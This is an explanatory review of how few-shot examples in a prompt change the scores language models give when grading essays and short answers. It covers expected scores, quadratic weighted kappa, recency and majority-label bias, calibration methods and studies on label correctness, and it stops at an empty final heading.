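# How in-context examples change the scores language models give, and how those models treat atypical responses

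## What does it mean for a language model to score a response from examples?

Automated scoring uses software to grade work that people would otherwise grade, such as essays, short answers and recorded speech. Much of the recent research concerns large language models, which take in text and compute a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. A teacher or testing company gives the model the question, the marking rules and a student's answer, and the model returns a score. Many users also add to the prompt a few answers that people have already scored. These examples can change the score the model gives, with no explanation of how.

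### Rubrics, raters and exemplars

A constructed response is an answer that the test taker produces, in writing, speech or some other form, instead of picking from a list. Few such answers are simply right or wrong, so test developers write a rubric that sets out what earns each score. The score represents a construct, which is the knowledge or skill the test is supposed to measure.

A rubric may require "adequate development" of an idea, but a new rater still has to learn how much development is adequate. Raters learn this from exemplars, which are real responses whose scores a panel of experts has agreed on, often with notes explaining each score. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), from ETS, the American organisation behind the TOEFL and GRE tests, calls for exemplars in a variety of styles at every score point. It also calls for including unusual responses, so that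 raters know how to score them or when to pass them to a more expert colleague.

After training, raters take a qualifying test. Supervisors then keep checking them by mixing pre-scored responses in with the others (about one in twenty, in one programme that ETS describes). Each rater should apply the rubric the same way every time, and ETS (2010) stressed that even raters who know the subject need training in the scoring procedure to do this.

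### A scoring prompt

A prompt for a language model can hold much the same materials in miniature. This invented one uses a scale of 1 to 3:

> Score the last response from 1 to 3. Give only the score.
>
> Question: Why does a puddle disappear on a sunny day?
>
> Rubric: 3 = the water turns to vapour, and heat is the cause. 2 = the water turns to vapour, with no cause given. 1 = anything else.
>
> Response: It soaks into the road because the road is dry. Score: 1
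>
> Response: The sun warms the water until it evaporates. Score: 3
>
> Response: The water becomes a gas and floats off. Score:

The two scored responses are in-context examples, which many papers call demonstrations or shots. The last response is the target response. Scoring without examples is called zero-shot, and scoring with a few examples is called few-shot. Under this rubric, the target should get a 2.

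Published prompts can be just as plain. *LLMs in Short Answer Scoring* (Chamieh, Zesch and Giebermann, 2024) includes one with a question from the United States citizenship exam, six answers marked 1 or 0, and a seventh answer with its score left blank. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) used two high-school biology questions and a rubric of ten yes-or-no categories, with a separate prompt for each category and question. Each prompt gave the model a role, defined the task, explained the category and listed up to ten scored answers, half of them positive.

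Giving a model examples resembles training a rater, but the effect of the examples ends with the prompt. They don't change the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output). An investigator can therefore delete the examples, run the same target response again and compare the two results. Nobody can do this with a rater who has already studied the exemplars, because the rater keeps what the training taught.

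### Expected score, score shift and margin

The model computes a probability for every possible next token at the blank after the last "Score:". An investigator can keep the probabilities of "1", "2" and "3" and rescale them to sum to one. p(k | x, D) denotes the resulting probability of score k, where x is the target response and D is the list of in-context examples, with the question and rubric held fixed. D is a list rather than a set because order can matter. For example, a model may give extra probability to the score of the last example (recency bias). It may also give extra probability to the score that occurs most often (majority-label bias).

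The expected score is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability:

S(x, D) = Σₖ k · p(k | x, D)

Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, used this formula to score learners' essays with three language models, on ten levels from 0 to 9 and without examples. The effect of a set of examples is then a subtraction. The score shift is S(x, D) − S(x, no examples). Suppose the puddle prompt gives these probabilities:

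| | p(1) | p(2) | p(3) | Expected score | Most likely score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Two examples | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2 |

The examples lowered the model's score for this response from 2.1 to 1.8, a score shift of −0.3.

A margin is the log-probability of one label minus that of another, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. In the table, the margin of label 2 over label 3 is ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 without examples and ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 with them, a rise of 1.28 nats. Margins suit yes-or-no rubrics and pass marks, where a single boundary counts. They also show changes that barely affect the expected score when a model is already confident. On a scale of 0 to 1, raising the probability of a 1 from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than 0.01 to the expected score but 2.3 nats to the margin.

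### What the printed score leaves out

The most likely score is 2 in both rows of the table, so a user who sees only the printed score would conclude that the examples did nothing. A user could just as easily overestimate their effect. If the probability of 2 falls from 0.46 to 0.44 and the probability of 3 rises from 0.44 to 0.46, the most likely score rises from 2 to 3, but the expected score rises by only 0.02.

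*TrustJudge* (2025) includes a theorem that two different probability distributions can yield the same score when the scorer keeps only the most likely value, and that the expected score can tell them apart. It does not always do so, since an even split between 1 and 3 has the same expected score as a certain 2. Still, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the mean of the distribution consistently outperformed the most likely score, whether the model rated outputs singly, in pairs or in lists. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), a study of corporate climate disclosures, ratings weighted by the probabilities from OpenAI's interface separated A-List companies from the others better than the printed ratings did.

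Many studies have access only to the score the model prints. Chamieh and colleagues took the last whole number in the model's output, or assigned a random score within the range if there was none. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues ran every prompt three times and kept the majority result. Printed scores also vary from run to run. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the same 82 judgements and found that 11 verdicts differed. When researchers add examples and a score changes, they have to rule out this variation before attributing the change to the examples.

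Repeating each prompt helps if the model samples its score from the full distribution, but with the probabilities in the table, estimating the shift of −0.3 to a standard error of 0.1 would take about 85 runs per prompt. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the most likely token at each step, so repetition adds little.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that when a model writes out its reasoning before giving a score, the distribution over scores is often sharper, so the mean is close to the most likely score. By then, the written reasoning has largely determined the score. An expected score computed after a single chain of reasoning therefore misses how scores vary between chains. This affects many uses of current models, which commonly reason by default.

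### Agreement with human raters

None of these quantities measures whether a score is right. For that, researchers compare model scores with human ones, most often by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

QWK = 1 − (Σ w · observed) / (Σ w · expected)

Here w is the squared distance between the two scores, "observed" is the number of responses with a given pair of scores, and "expected" is the number that chance would produce if each rater kept the same totals but scored without regard to the other. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Take ten responses on a scale of 1 to 3:

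| | Model: 1 | Model: 2 | Model: 3 | Human total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Human: 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Human: 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model total | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Seven responses lie on the diagonal, where w is 0. The two scores differ by one point for each of the other three, so the observed disagreement is 3. The human gave three of the ten responses a 1 and the model gave three a 3, so by chance the top right cell would hold 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9 responses. Multiplied by the cell's weight of 4, that adds 3.6 to the expected disagreement. The six cells off the diagonal add up to 11, so QWK is 1 − 3/11, or 0.73.

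QWK can stay high even when every score is a little too harsh. Suppose a model scores ten essays on a scale of 1 to 6, with two essays at each human score from 2 to 6, and gives each essay exactly one point too few. The model never agrees with the human rater, but the observed disagreement is 10 and the expected disagreement is 50, so QWK is 0.80. Few readers would guess from that figure that every score was wrong. QWK values from different scales should not be ranked against each other. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* makes the general point that agreement statistics cannot establish the amount or type of rater inaccuracy.

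For this reason Rao and Callison-Burch report the mean offset, the average model score minus the average human score, beside QWK. They ran three inexpensive commercial language models and Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, on seven collections of human-rated texts with graded scales. On six of the seven, all four gave lower scores on average than the human raters had. The gap was widest for essays by learners of English, where 36.3% of the human ratings were in the top two levels, while none of the four put more than 4.2% there. Some of that gap comes from the human labels, because nearly half were averages half-way between two levels, which the researchers rounded up. The rest may reflect conventions that guided the human raters but do not appear in the rubric text the models received. Rao and Callison-Burch offer this as a conjecture, and a second classifier, Perplexity's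 Decider, did not fit it. They propose exemplar essays for each level as one way to test the conjecture, but they did not run that test.

An average error also doesn't show where on the scale the errors fall. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues counted how many of the ten rubric categories each scorer marked differently from a biology education expert. On the question about smoking and exercise, GPT-5.2 differed on an average of 0.09 categories for fully correct answers and 2.96 for answers with six of the ten categories right. A second human expert differed on an average of 0.43 categories for the answers with six right.

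Adding examples may raise QWK without making the model better at telling a good essay from a weak one. In the harsh case, adding one point to every score would raise QWK from 0.80 to 1 without changing how the model ranks the essays. The score shift for each response helps to show whether a rise in QWK comes from this kind of correction.

### From features to prompts, and the atypical response

Explaining a machine's score used to be easier. A feature-based scoring engine, such as ETS's e-rater, computes features of the text, for instance its length, its rate of grammatical errors or the range of its vocabulary. Developers fit a statistical model to responses that people have scored, which gives each feature a weight, and the engine combines the weighted features into a score. When an essay scores badly, a developer can look up which features lowered the score. ETS notes that a feature may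 have no direct tie to the construct, but the developer can at least see when such a feature has affected the score.

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues recount that fine-tuned neural networks came next. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters using scored responses, and it removes the need for hand-made features. In their own study, the responses came from 669 students. Prompted language models need only the rubric and a few examples. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, write that this approach is appealing because it saves labour. They also place scoring systems along a continuum of transparency. A prompted model has no table of features and weights for a developer to consult.

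In a paper that includes a trial of GPT-4 as a scorer, Casabianca and colleagues ask what evidence a testing organisation would need before using generative AI where the stakes are high. They suggest that explaining how in-context examples affect a score there could show how a model treats atypical responses. An atypical response is unlike those the scoring system was designed for or shown. It may be worthless or good in an unusual way.

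The suggestion has some merit, because human raters learn to handle atypical responses from exemplars, and few-shot prompts are much less likely to include such responses. Chamieh and colleagues and Gurin Schleifer and colleagues picked their examples at random within each score or category. If one response in a hundred is atypical, ten random examples will include at least one about 10% of the time. The other 90% or so of prompts won't show the model how to score an essay on the wrong topic, or a correct answer that no one expected.

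## How much do examples change the scores?

How much examples change the scores depends on the model, the scores attached to the examples and the order of the examples. In one large experiment, reordering three examples changed one OpenAI model's essay ratings by an average of almost 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but barely changed another's. Those models date from 2023 and early 2024. Studies of newer models have mostly tested whether examples bring scores closer to human judgement, with conflicting results.

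### Yoshida's experiment

*The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2024) compared three versions of GPT-3.5 with three versions of GPT-4, which cost about ten times as much. The essays came from TOEFL11, a public collection of 12,100 essays by people taking an English test, each rated high, medium or low by experts. Yoshida drew three essays at each level for each of the collection's eight questions, 72 in all. Every prompt with examples also included a five-point rubric, and the examples were labeled 4 if rated high, 3 if medium and 2 if low.

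The prompts covered every arrangement of up to three example scores. There are 3 arrangements of one example, 9 of two and 27 of three, and Yoshida filled each with three different sets of essays. Adding a prompt without examples brought the total to 118 prompts. Six models rated 72 essays under each prompt, for a total of 50,976 ratings.

Yoshida then fitted a regression for each essay and model, using only the prompts with three examples. It predicts the rating, divided by 5, from the number of high, medium and low examples and from the score of the last example. Yoshida rescaled these predictors to a standard deviation of 1, so the published coefficients need converting before anyone can read them as rubric points. The last example is high in a third of the prompts, and a 0-or-1 variable that equals 1 a third of the time has a standard deviation of √(1/3 × 2/3) = 0.471. For GPT-3.5 of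 January 2024, the coefficient is 0.0150 for a high last example and −0.0207 for a low one, a difference of 0.0357. In rubric points, that is

0.0357 / 0.471 × 5 = 0.38

This is the average gain from ending on a high example instead of a low one when the mix of examples stays the same. It is a difference between two score shifts, since the score without examples cancels out. If ratings change only in whole points, roughly two in five would change by one. The same conversion, with a standard deviation of 0.816 for the counts, gives the effect of exchanging an earlier low example for a high one:

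| Model version | Last example high instead of low, same mix | One earlier example high instead of low |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | +0.27 | +0.01 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | +0.33 | +0.01 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | +0.38 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

Recency bias is clear in all three versions of GPT-3.5 and slight in the oldest version of GPT-4. In the two later versions of GPT-4, ending the list of examples with high or low scores makes little difference.

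The right-hand column gives little support to majority-label bias. Yoshida reports a significant majority-label bias in GPT-3.5, but the paper's definition includes any effect, in either direction, of how many examples have a given score. In the January 2024 version, adding more low-scoring examples raised the ratings, which is the opposite of a pull towards the most common score. This may be because an essay looks better beside weak ones, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

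The same change in example order can improve one model's scoring and worsen another's. Without examples, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 tended to rate essays too high and the November version too low. Yoshida ran a second regression on quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures agreement with the experts. Its converted coefficients imply that ending on a low example instead of a high one raised QWK by about 0.09 in the June version and lowered it by about 0.10 in the November version. Yoshida suggests that the low example corrected the June version's tendency to rate too high and reinforced the November version's tendency to rate too low, but notes that this does not explain every result.

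Whether examples helped also varied by version. The two newer versions of GPT-3.5 agreed with the experts more when given most sets of examples than when given none, and with some sets they beat the November 2023 GPT-4. The January 2024 GPT-4 did best with no examples. The oldest GPT-4 had the highest average agreement of the six versions and varied least from one set of examples to another.

These results come from 72 essays, with equal numbers at each level, which is rarely true of a real class. On average, the example scores and their order explain only 20% to 24% of the variation in GPT-3.5's ratings of a single essay. Most of the rest probably comes from which essays served as examples, or from combinations of scores that the regression leaves out.

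### Order and balance in newer models

In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026) found signs of recency bias in a model newer than GPT-3.5, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They used school-leaving exams, which Austrian teachers grade from 1 (best) to 5 (fail). In their few-shot set-up, the model graded each example itself and then received the correct grade before seeing the next one. It graded the target exams too harshly when the examples ran from best to worst, and too generously when they ran from worst to best. Two mixed orders, 1-5-2-4-3 and 1-5-3, worked badly for both strong and weak exams. Both end on a 3, so a pull towards the last grade would also explain this result. Kubesch and colleagues describe these effects from trial runs and do not give their size.

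Majority-label bias is easier to see in a yes-or-no judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller Meta model, to accept or reject another model's answers to questions about video clips by comparing each one with a reference answer. They kept 200 answers from each of two datasets fixed and varied the four examples in the judge's prompt.

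With three accepted examples and one rejected, the judge accepted 86.0% of the answers in the first dataset, where the human consensus accepted 56.5%. In the second dataset, it accepted 83.0%, while the humans accepted 63.5%. But with one accepted example and three rejected, the judge's rates were 58.0% and 64.0%, both within 1.5 points of the human rates. With balanced examples, its rates were within 2.5 points of the human rates.

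Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards acceptance, so accepted examples reinforce this lean while rejected ones must first overcome it. But the acceptance rates don't show such a lean. With balanced examples, the judge was slightly stricter than the humans in three of four cases. Another possibility is that many rejected answers lie just below the boundary, while most accepted ones lie well above it. Examples that shifted the judge equally in either direction would then turn many rejections into acceptances but few acceptances into rejections. The margin between "yes" and "no" would show which explanation is right, but the researchers did not record it. They also used only one set of examples for each skew, and the accept-heavy set had a different mix of question types from the others.

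The choice of examples can matter even when there is only one. Over five random draws of a single example, the share of answers the judge accepted on the full test set of the first dataset ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%. Many evaluations report this share as the accuracy of the model under test. One draw put it 16 points above the result without examples, and a researcher who had tried only that draw would have reported a large gain. The mean of all five draws was 6 points above, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.13). In this part of the study, the model that wrote the answers also received the examples, so the judge may not be the only cause of the spread.

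### Do examples make scores more accurate?

A judge's prompt may include a single scored answer for comparison. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists the score of a reference answer among the parts of a prompt that can bias a judge. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested whether such a reference helps on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark of 1,753 queries, each with four answers, one of them correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode off, scored every answer from 1 to 10. It got a query right only if it scored the correct answer higher than each of the other three.

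For each query, Lail and Markham picked another query at random and put one of its answers in the prompt as a reference, with a score that GPT-5.4 had given it. The reference was a correct answer ("high"), an incorrect one ("low"), one of each, or an answer from a different category of query. They also compared a single score per answer with the average of eight.

| Accuracy by reference in the prompt | None | High | Low | Both | Other category |
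|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 71.7% | 72.4% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 72.4% |
| Eight calls averaged | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.7% | 81.5% | 81.7% |

With one call, no reference added more than 2.1 points, which is the baseline's margin of error. With eight calls, the gains disappeared. Averaging without a reference added 9.8 points. Lail and Markham conclude that a reference makes the scores slightly more consistent, but that averaging makes the reference unnecessary.

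Their measure doesn't show how far the scores themselves moved. GPT-5.4 saw the same reference beside all four answers to a query. If the reference had raised every score by a point, the correct answer would usually still have scored highest, and accuracy would barely have changed. That shift would matter to a school that uses a pass mark, because more answers could pass.

Other studies report large gains from examples. *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (2026) tested three small open models on speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The models had to label correct information units, roughly the words that tell the listener something accurate and relevant. The study measured performance by F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true units it finds. Examples raised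 F1 from 0.620 to 0.817 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.549 to 0.776 for Mistral-7B and from 0.385 to 0.782 for Qwen2.5-7B. A fixed set of examples did as well as examples chosen separately for each stretch of speech.

Wei, Beckman and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis*, gave GPT-4o-mini up to five examples for each of three labels (correct, partially correct and incorrect). Its accuracy in labeling students' short answers rose by 5% to 15%, depending on the dataset.

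In the Austrian exams, the result depended on how many examples the model saw and how Kubesch and colleagues chose them. For the final grade, QWK was 0.29 with the rubric alone. It rose to 0.48 when the prompt included the single most similar graded exam, and to 0.40 with one excellent, one average and one failed exam. With an exam at every grade, it fell to 0.25. With three examples and instructions to reason step by step, QWK was only 0.23, yet this run matched the human grade exactly more often than any other, in 32.8% of cases. These comparisons are fragile because most results come from one run and only one person had graded each exam. The percentages for exact matches also suggest that some runs covered about 80 exams instead of all 101.

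The evidence from research assessment is weaker still. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) found that examples improved the correlation with article quality scores in 6 of 10 cases. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least six improvements would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Some models, including Google's Gemma 3 27B, improved substantially. Llama 4 did poorly, possibly because it sometimes scored the examples along with the target article.

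The one existing meta-analysis of short-answer scoring, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026), does not compare zero-shot with few-shot scoring. It pools 890 QWK results from eight studies, all on the same ten questions for American school pupils, and estimates how QWK varies with the size and type of the model and the kind of question. It adjusts for the method, such as prompting or fine-tuning, but does not estimate each method's effect.

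Hardy cites Chamieh and colleagues' finding that no GPT model improved as the number of examples rose, and that many got worse. Hardy's meta-analysis also found that, for several questions, results varied more between studies and methods than between models. How researchers set up a scorer can therefore matter as much as which model they choose, although examples are only one part of the set-up. Hardy's headline result is that GPT-style models agree less with human raters than models that read a text in both directions. This shows little about the effect of examples, because most of the GPT-style results came from prompting, while most of the others came from fine-tuned models.

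### Why the results conflict

One proposed reason is that strong models need examples less. Yoshida's results on recency bias fit this, since the bias was much weaker in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. But a model's size doesn't predict whether examples will make it more accurate. The small models in the aphasia study became much more accurate, while GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy went from 79.2% to 79.0% when Lail and Markham gave it a low reference and averaged eight calls.

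Wei and colleagues compared prompts that contained a rubric with prompts that contained examples. On two sets of statistics questions, a rubric that named the concepts a good answer needs beat the examples by about 10% and 8%. On a third dataset, where the rubric described good answers only in general terms, as fulfilling the requirements of the task, it tied for the worst result. No prompt contained both a rubric and examples, so the comparison does not show what, if anything, examples add to a good rubric.

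Two other studies added examples to prompts that already contained scoring criteria. For the Austrian exams, adding one similar exam to a prompt with the rubric raised QWK by 0.19. Lail and Markham added a low reference to a prompt that had a one-sentence criterion for the category of query. With eight calls, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and from 81.5% to 79.2% for GPT-5.4 mini. Examples can therefore help even when the prompt includes a rubric, but they may help less when the rubric is specific enough.

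The effect of examples also depends on the task, and they should help most where the model hasn't already learned the convention. Counting information units in aphasic speech follows conventions that a short instruction may not convey, whereas GPT-5.4's training data probably includes many discussions of what makes an answer to a query helpful or correct.

The choice of measure may explain as much as any of these. Examples seem to work partly by raising or lowering scores overall, as they did in Yoshida's experiment. The large gains appear on QWK, F1 and exact accuracy, which are all sensitive to such shifts. The gains are small or uncertain for picking the best of four answers and for correlating scores with quality, which depend mostly on the order of the responses. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies differ in many other ways. Researchers could test it easily by reporting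 a rank correlation and the mean offset beside QWK, with and without examples.

### Correcting the bias by calibration

If examples push a model towards certain scores, the simplest remedy is to balance them. Ahmad and colleagues recommend doing this and averaging the results over at least four draws of examples. To reduce recency bias, a user could run three examples in all six orders and average the scores, which takes six times as many runs.

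Another approach leaves the examples alone and corrects the probabilities. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed contextual calibration in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), the paper that described majority-label and recency bias in GPT-3. The user keeps the prompt and its examples but replaces the target response with something that has no content, such as "N/A". If the model still prefers one score, the preference must come from the prompt or from the model's own habits. The user then divides each score's probability for the real response by its probability for the empty one, and rescales the results to sum to one:

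q(k | x, D) = [p(k | x, D) / p(k | c, D)] / Σⱼ [p(j | x, D) / p(j | c, D)]

Here c is the content-free input, and x and D are the target response and the examples, as before. Suppose that most of the examples in a prompt carry a 3:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target response | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| "N/A" in its place | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
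| Target divided by "N/A" | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | |
| Rescaled to sum to one | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.17 |

The model gave a score of 3 the same probability for "N/A" as for the real response, so the correction lowers that probability. The expected score falls from 2.50 to 2.17, and the most likely score changes from 3 to 2.

The correction is harder to apply to scoring than to many other classification tasks. "N/A" has no sentiment, but it deserves the lowest score as an answer to an exam question, and a competent scorer will give it that. If the model assigned "N/A" probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the same division would raise the target's expected score to 2.74. The correction would treat a sound judgement as a bias and inflate the score of every other response.

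Batch calibration (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024) estimates the bias from a batch of real responses instead of an empty input, by averaging the probabilities the model gives for each score. If the averages were 0.15, 0.25 and 0.60, dividing by them as before would bring the expected score of the target to 2.12. But an average of 0.60 for the top score could also mean that most of the class wrote excellent answers, in which case the correction would lower their scores. Distinguishing bias from excellent answers requires responses that people have scored.

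Both methods need the probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. They also do little for a model that reasons before it scores, because its probabilities are often extreme by the time it scores. If such a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.999, correcting for a threefold preference for "yes" over "no" lowers it only to 0.997, even if the examples influenced the reasoning from the start.

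Each method applies the same correction to every response. In the worked case, contextual calibration lowers the margin of 3 over 2 by ln(0.60/0.20) = 1.10 nats, whatever the student wrote. With a yes-or-no judge, this changes the threshold for acceptance but not the order of the responses. Neither method can correct for an example that raises the scores of some responses and lowers those of others, or for a model that cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Ahmad and colleagues expect calibration to reduce the bias they found, though they did not test it, and their results show that many errors would remain. With one balanced set of examples, the judge's acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of the human rate, yet 69 of its 200 verdicts disagreed with the human consensus (33 false acceptances and 36 false rejections).

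## Which part of an example changes the score?

An in-context example contains a response, a score and a layout, and each of these can affect how a model scores the next response. Researchers separate their effects by changing one at a time. On simple labeling tasks, early results suggested that the labels hardly needed to be correct, but later work found that correct labels often matter a good deal. There is less evidence on scoring with a rubric, but it suggests that a model can change its scores in response to the examples without agreeing more closely with the people who graded them.

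### Taking an example apart

In the puddle prompt from the first section, "It soaks into the road because the road is dry" has a score of 1 and "The sun warms the water until it evaporates" has a 3. These examples show the model some of the allowed scores (but not 2), the output format (a single digit after "Score:"), and the kind of text to expect (one short sentence in everyday words). They also link texts to scores, so that an answer mentioning evaporation and the sun's warmth earns a 3. Examples for human raters often include a written reason for the score as well.

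To test the link, an investigator can swap the two scores and run the same target response again. The texts, the format and the set of scores stay the same, and each score still occurs once. This is a corrupted-label control. If D is the list of examples with correct scores and D′ is the same list with wrong ones, the score shift splits into two parts:

S(x, D) − S(x, no examples) = [S(x, D′) − S(x, no examples)] + [S(x, D) − S(x, D′)]

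The first bracket is the shift that occurs even when the examples' scores are wrong. The second is the part that depends on which score goes with which response. In the puddle prompt, the total shift was 1.8 − 2.1 = −0.3. If the expected score were 1.9 with the two scores swapped, the first bracket would be 1.9 − 2.1 = −0.2 and the second would be 1.8 − 1.9 = −0.1.

The split is imperfect. Swapping the scores also changes which score comes last, so recency bias can account for some of the second bracket. Wrong scores may also mislead the model, and the second bracket would then include both the harm from wrong scores and the benefit of correct ones. Random scores mislead less, but on a task with two labels, about half of them will be correct.

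### Do the labels have to be right?

Much of this research began with tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples. Giving the examples random labels lowered performance by an average of only 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 points on multiple-choice tasks. They then altered the other parts of the examples, using nine of the datasets:

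| Part altered | Replacement | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Link between text and label | Random labels from the correct set | 0 to 5 points |
| Kind of text | Random sentences from an unrelated collection | 3 to 16 points in most set-ups |
| Set of labels | Random English words | 5 to 16 points when the model predicts the label directly |
| Format | Texts without labels, or labels without texts | About as bad as no examples, or worse |

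Examples with every label wrong were still better than no examples, although GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had learned the link between inputs and labels in training, not from the examples, and that the examples mainly showed them the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

The averages hid large differences between datasets. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of examples with correct labels. Across 17 datasets, each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points on average, so going from all correct to all wrong would lower it by about 30 points. The slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, on a dataset of hate speech. It was lowest on tasks that the models could barely do, where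 correct labels were unlikely to help much.

Accuracy also misses changes in confidence. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the log-probability of the correct label in three families of open models. With Llama 2 70B, random labels lowered it by 0.51 nats on film reviews and 0.80 nats on news topics, which reduces the typical probability of the correct label to 60% and 45% of its previous value. On a paraphrase task, the drop was only 0.04 nats. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues saw little effect partly because accuracy is a coarse measure. Kossen and colleagues also note that all but one of the earlier models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and that the harm from random labels grows with model size and the number of examples.

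Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in training. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to say who wrote each one. Almost all the models did better than chance, so they must have learned the link between message and writer from the examples.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the examples contradict a model's training. They reversed the labels, so that positive reviews were marked negative and negative ones positive. They measured accuracy against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples should fall below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while the GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%. Google's PaLM went as low as 31%, but the versions of PaLM with further training to follow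 instructions did not fall below chance.

Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that large models can override what they learned in training but small ones cannot. Kossen and colleagues dispute both claims. In their tests, models with as few as 7 billion parameters also shifted towards reversed labels. Even the largest models remained less certain with reversed labels than with correct ones, and this gap levelled off instead of closing as the researchers added examples.

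The PaLM result matters for scoring because most models now used as scorers have had instruction training. Such a model may keep applying its existing standard for a good answer when the examples imply a different one. But text-davinci-002, which also belongs to a family trained to follow instructions, followed the reversed labels closely, so the PaLM result may not hold for other models.

This work has established that labels can affect a model's predictions, and that a small change in average accuracy does not rule out such an effect. The size of the effect depends on the task and the model. Nearly all the evidence comes from labels such as "positive", whose meanings a model learned in training. A score of 2 means little without a standard, so correct scores might matter more in grading, unless the rubric already supplies the standard.

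There is less evidence on written reasons. Min and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, who altered the worked reasoning in examples for tasks such as maths problems. Replacing an example's reasoning with reasoning from a different example harmed performance significantly, while errors such as wrong equations did less harm. A rater's note on why an essay earned a 3 may have a different effect, since it explains a judgement rather than a calculation.

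### Correct examples that hurt

An example can have the right label and still make a model less accurate. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited the texts of examples but left the test reviews unchanged. Where an edit changed the right answer, they updated the label. For instance, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and changed the label from positive to negative.

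When all 32 examples were edited this way, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 56.9% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing examples with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", reduced accuracy much less, so the drop was not simply due to having fewer examples of the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model treats the reversal in the edited examples as part of the rule and applies it to ordinary reviews.

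The largest models in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families were almost unaffected. The same was broadly true of logic puzzles, where the researchers added distracting facts to eight examples and shuffled the premises, but kept the reasoning and answers. On the hard puzzles, these edits lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its 53.0% without examples, but lowered Qwen3.5-27B's only from 87.1% to 86.6%. Some models lost accuracy even with unedited examples. Gemma-4-31B solved 87.3% of the hard puzzles without examples and 85.9% with eight unedited ones, though a gap this small may be chance.

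The position of the edited examples also mattered, but its effect varied by model. When Qiu and colleagues edited 28 of the 32 film reviews, Llama-2-7B scored 58.1% with the edited reviews last and 72.9% with them in random positions. Llama-3.1-8B did worse when the edited reviews came first.

These findings make it harder to choose examples for a scoring prompt. Experts can check an example's score against the rubric, but whether the example helps also depends on the target response and the other examples. For instance, if every low-scoring example were short, a model could infer that short answers deserve low scores, even if all the examples were scored correctly.

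### Graded answers and keyword rules

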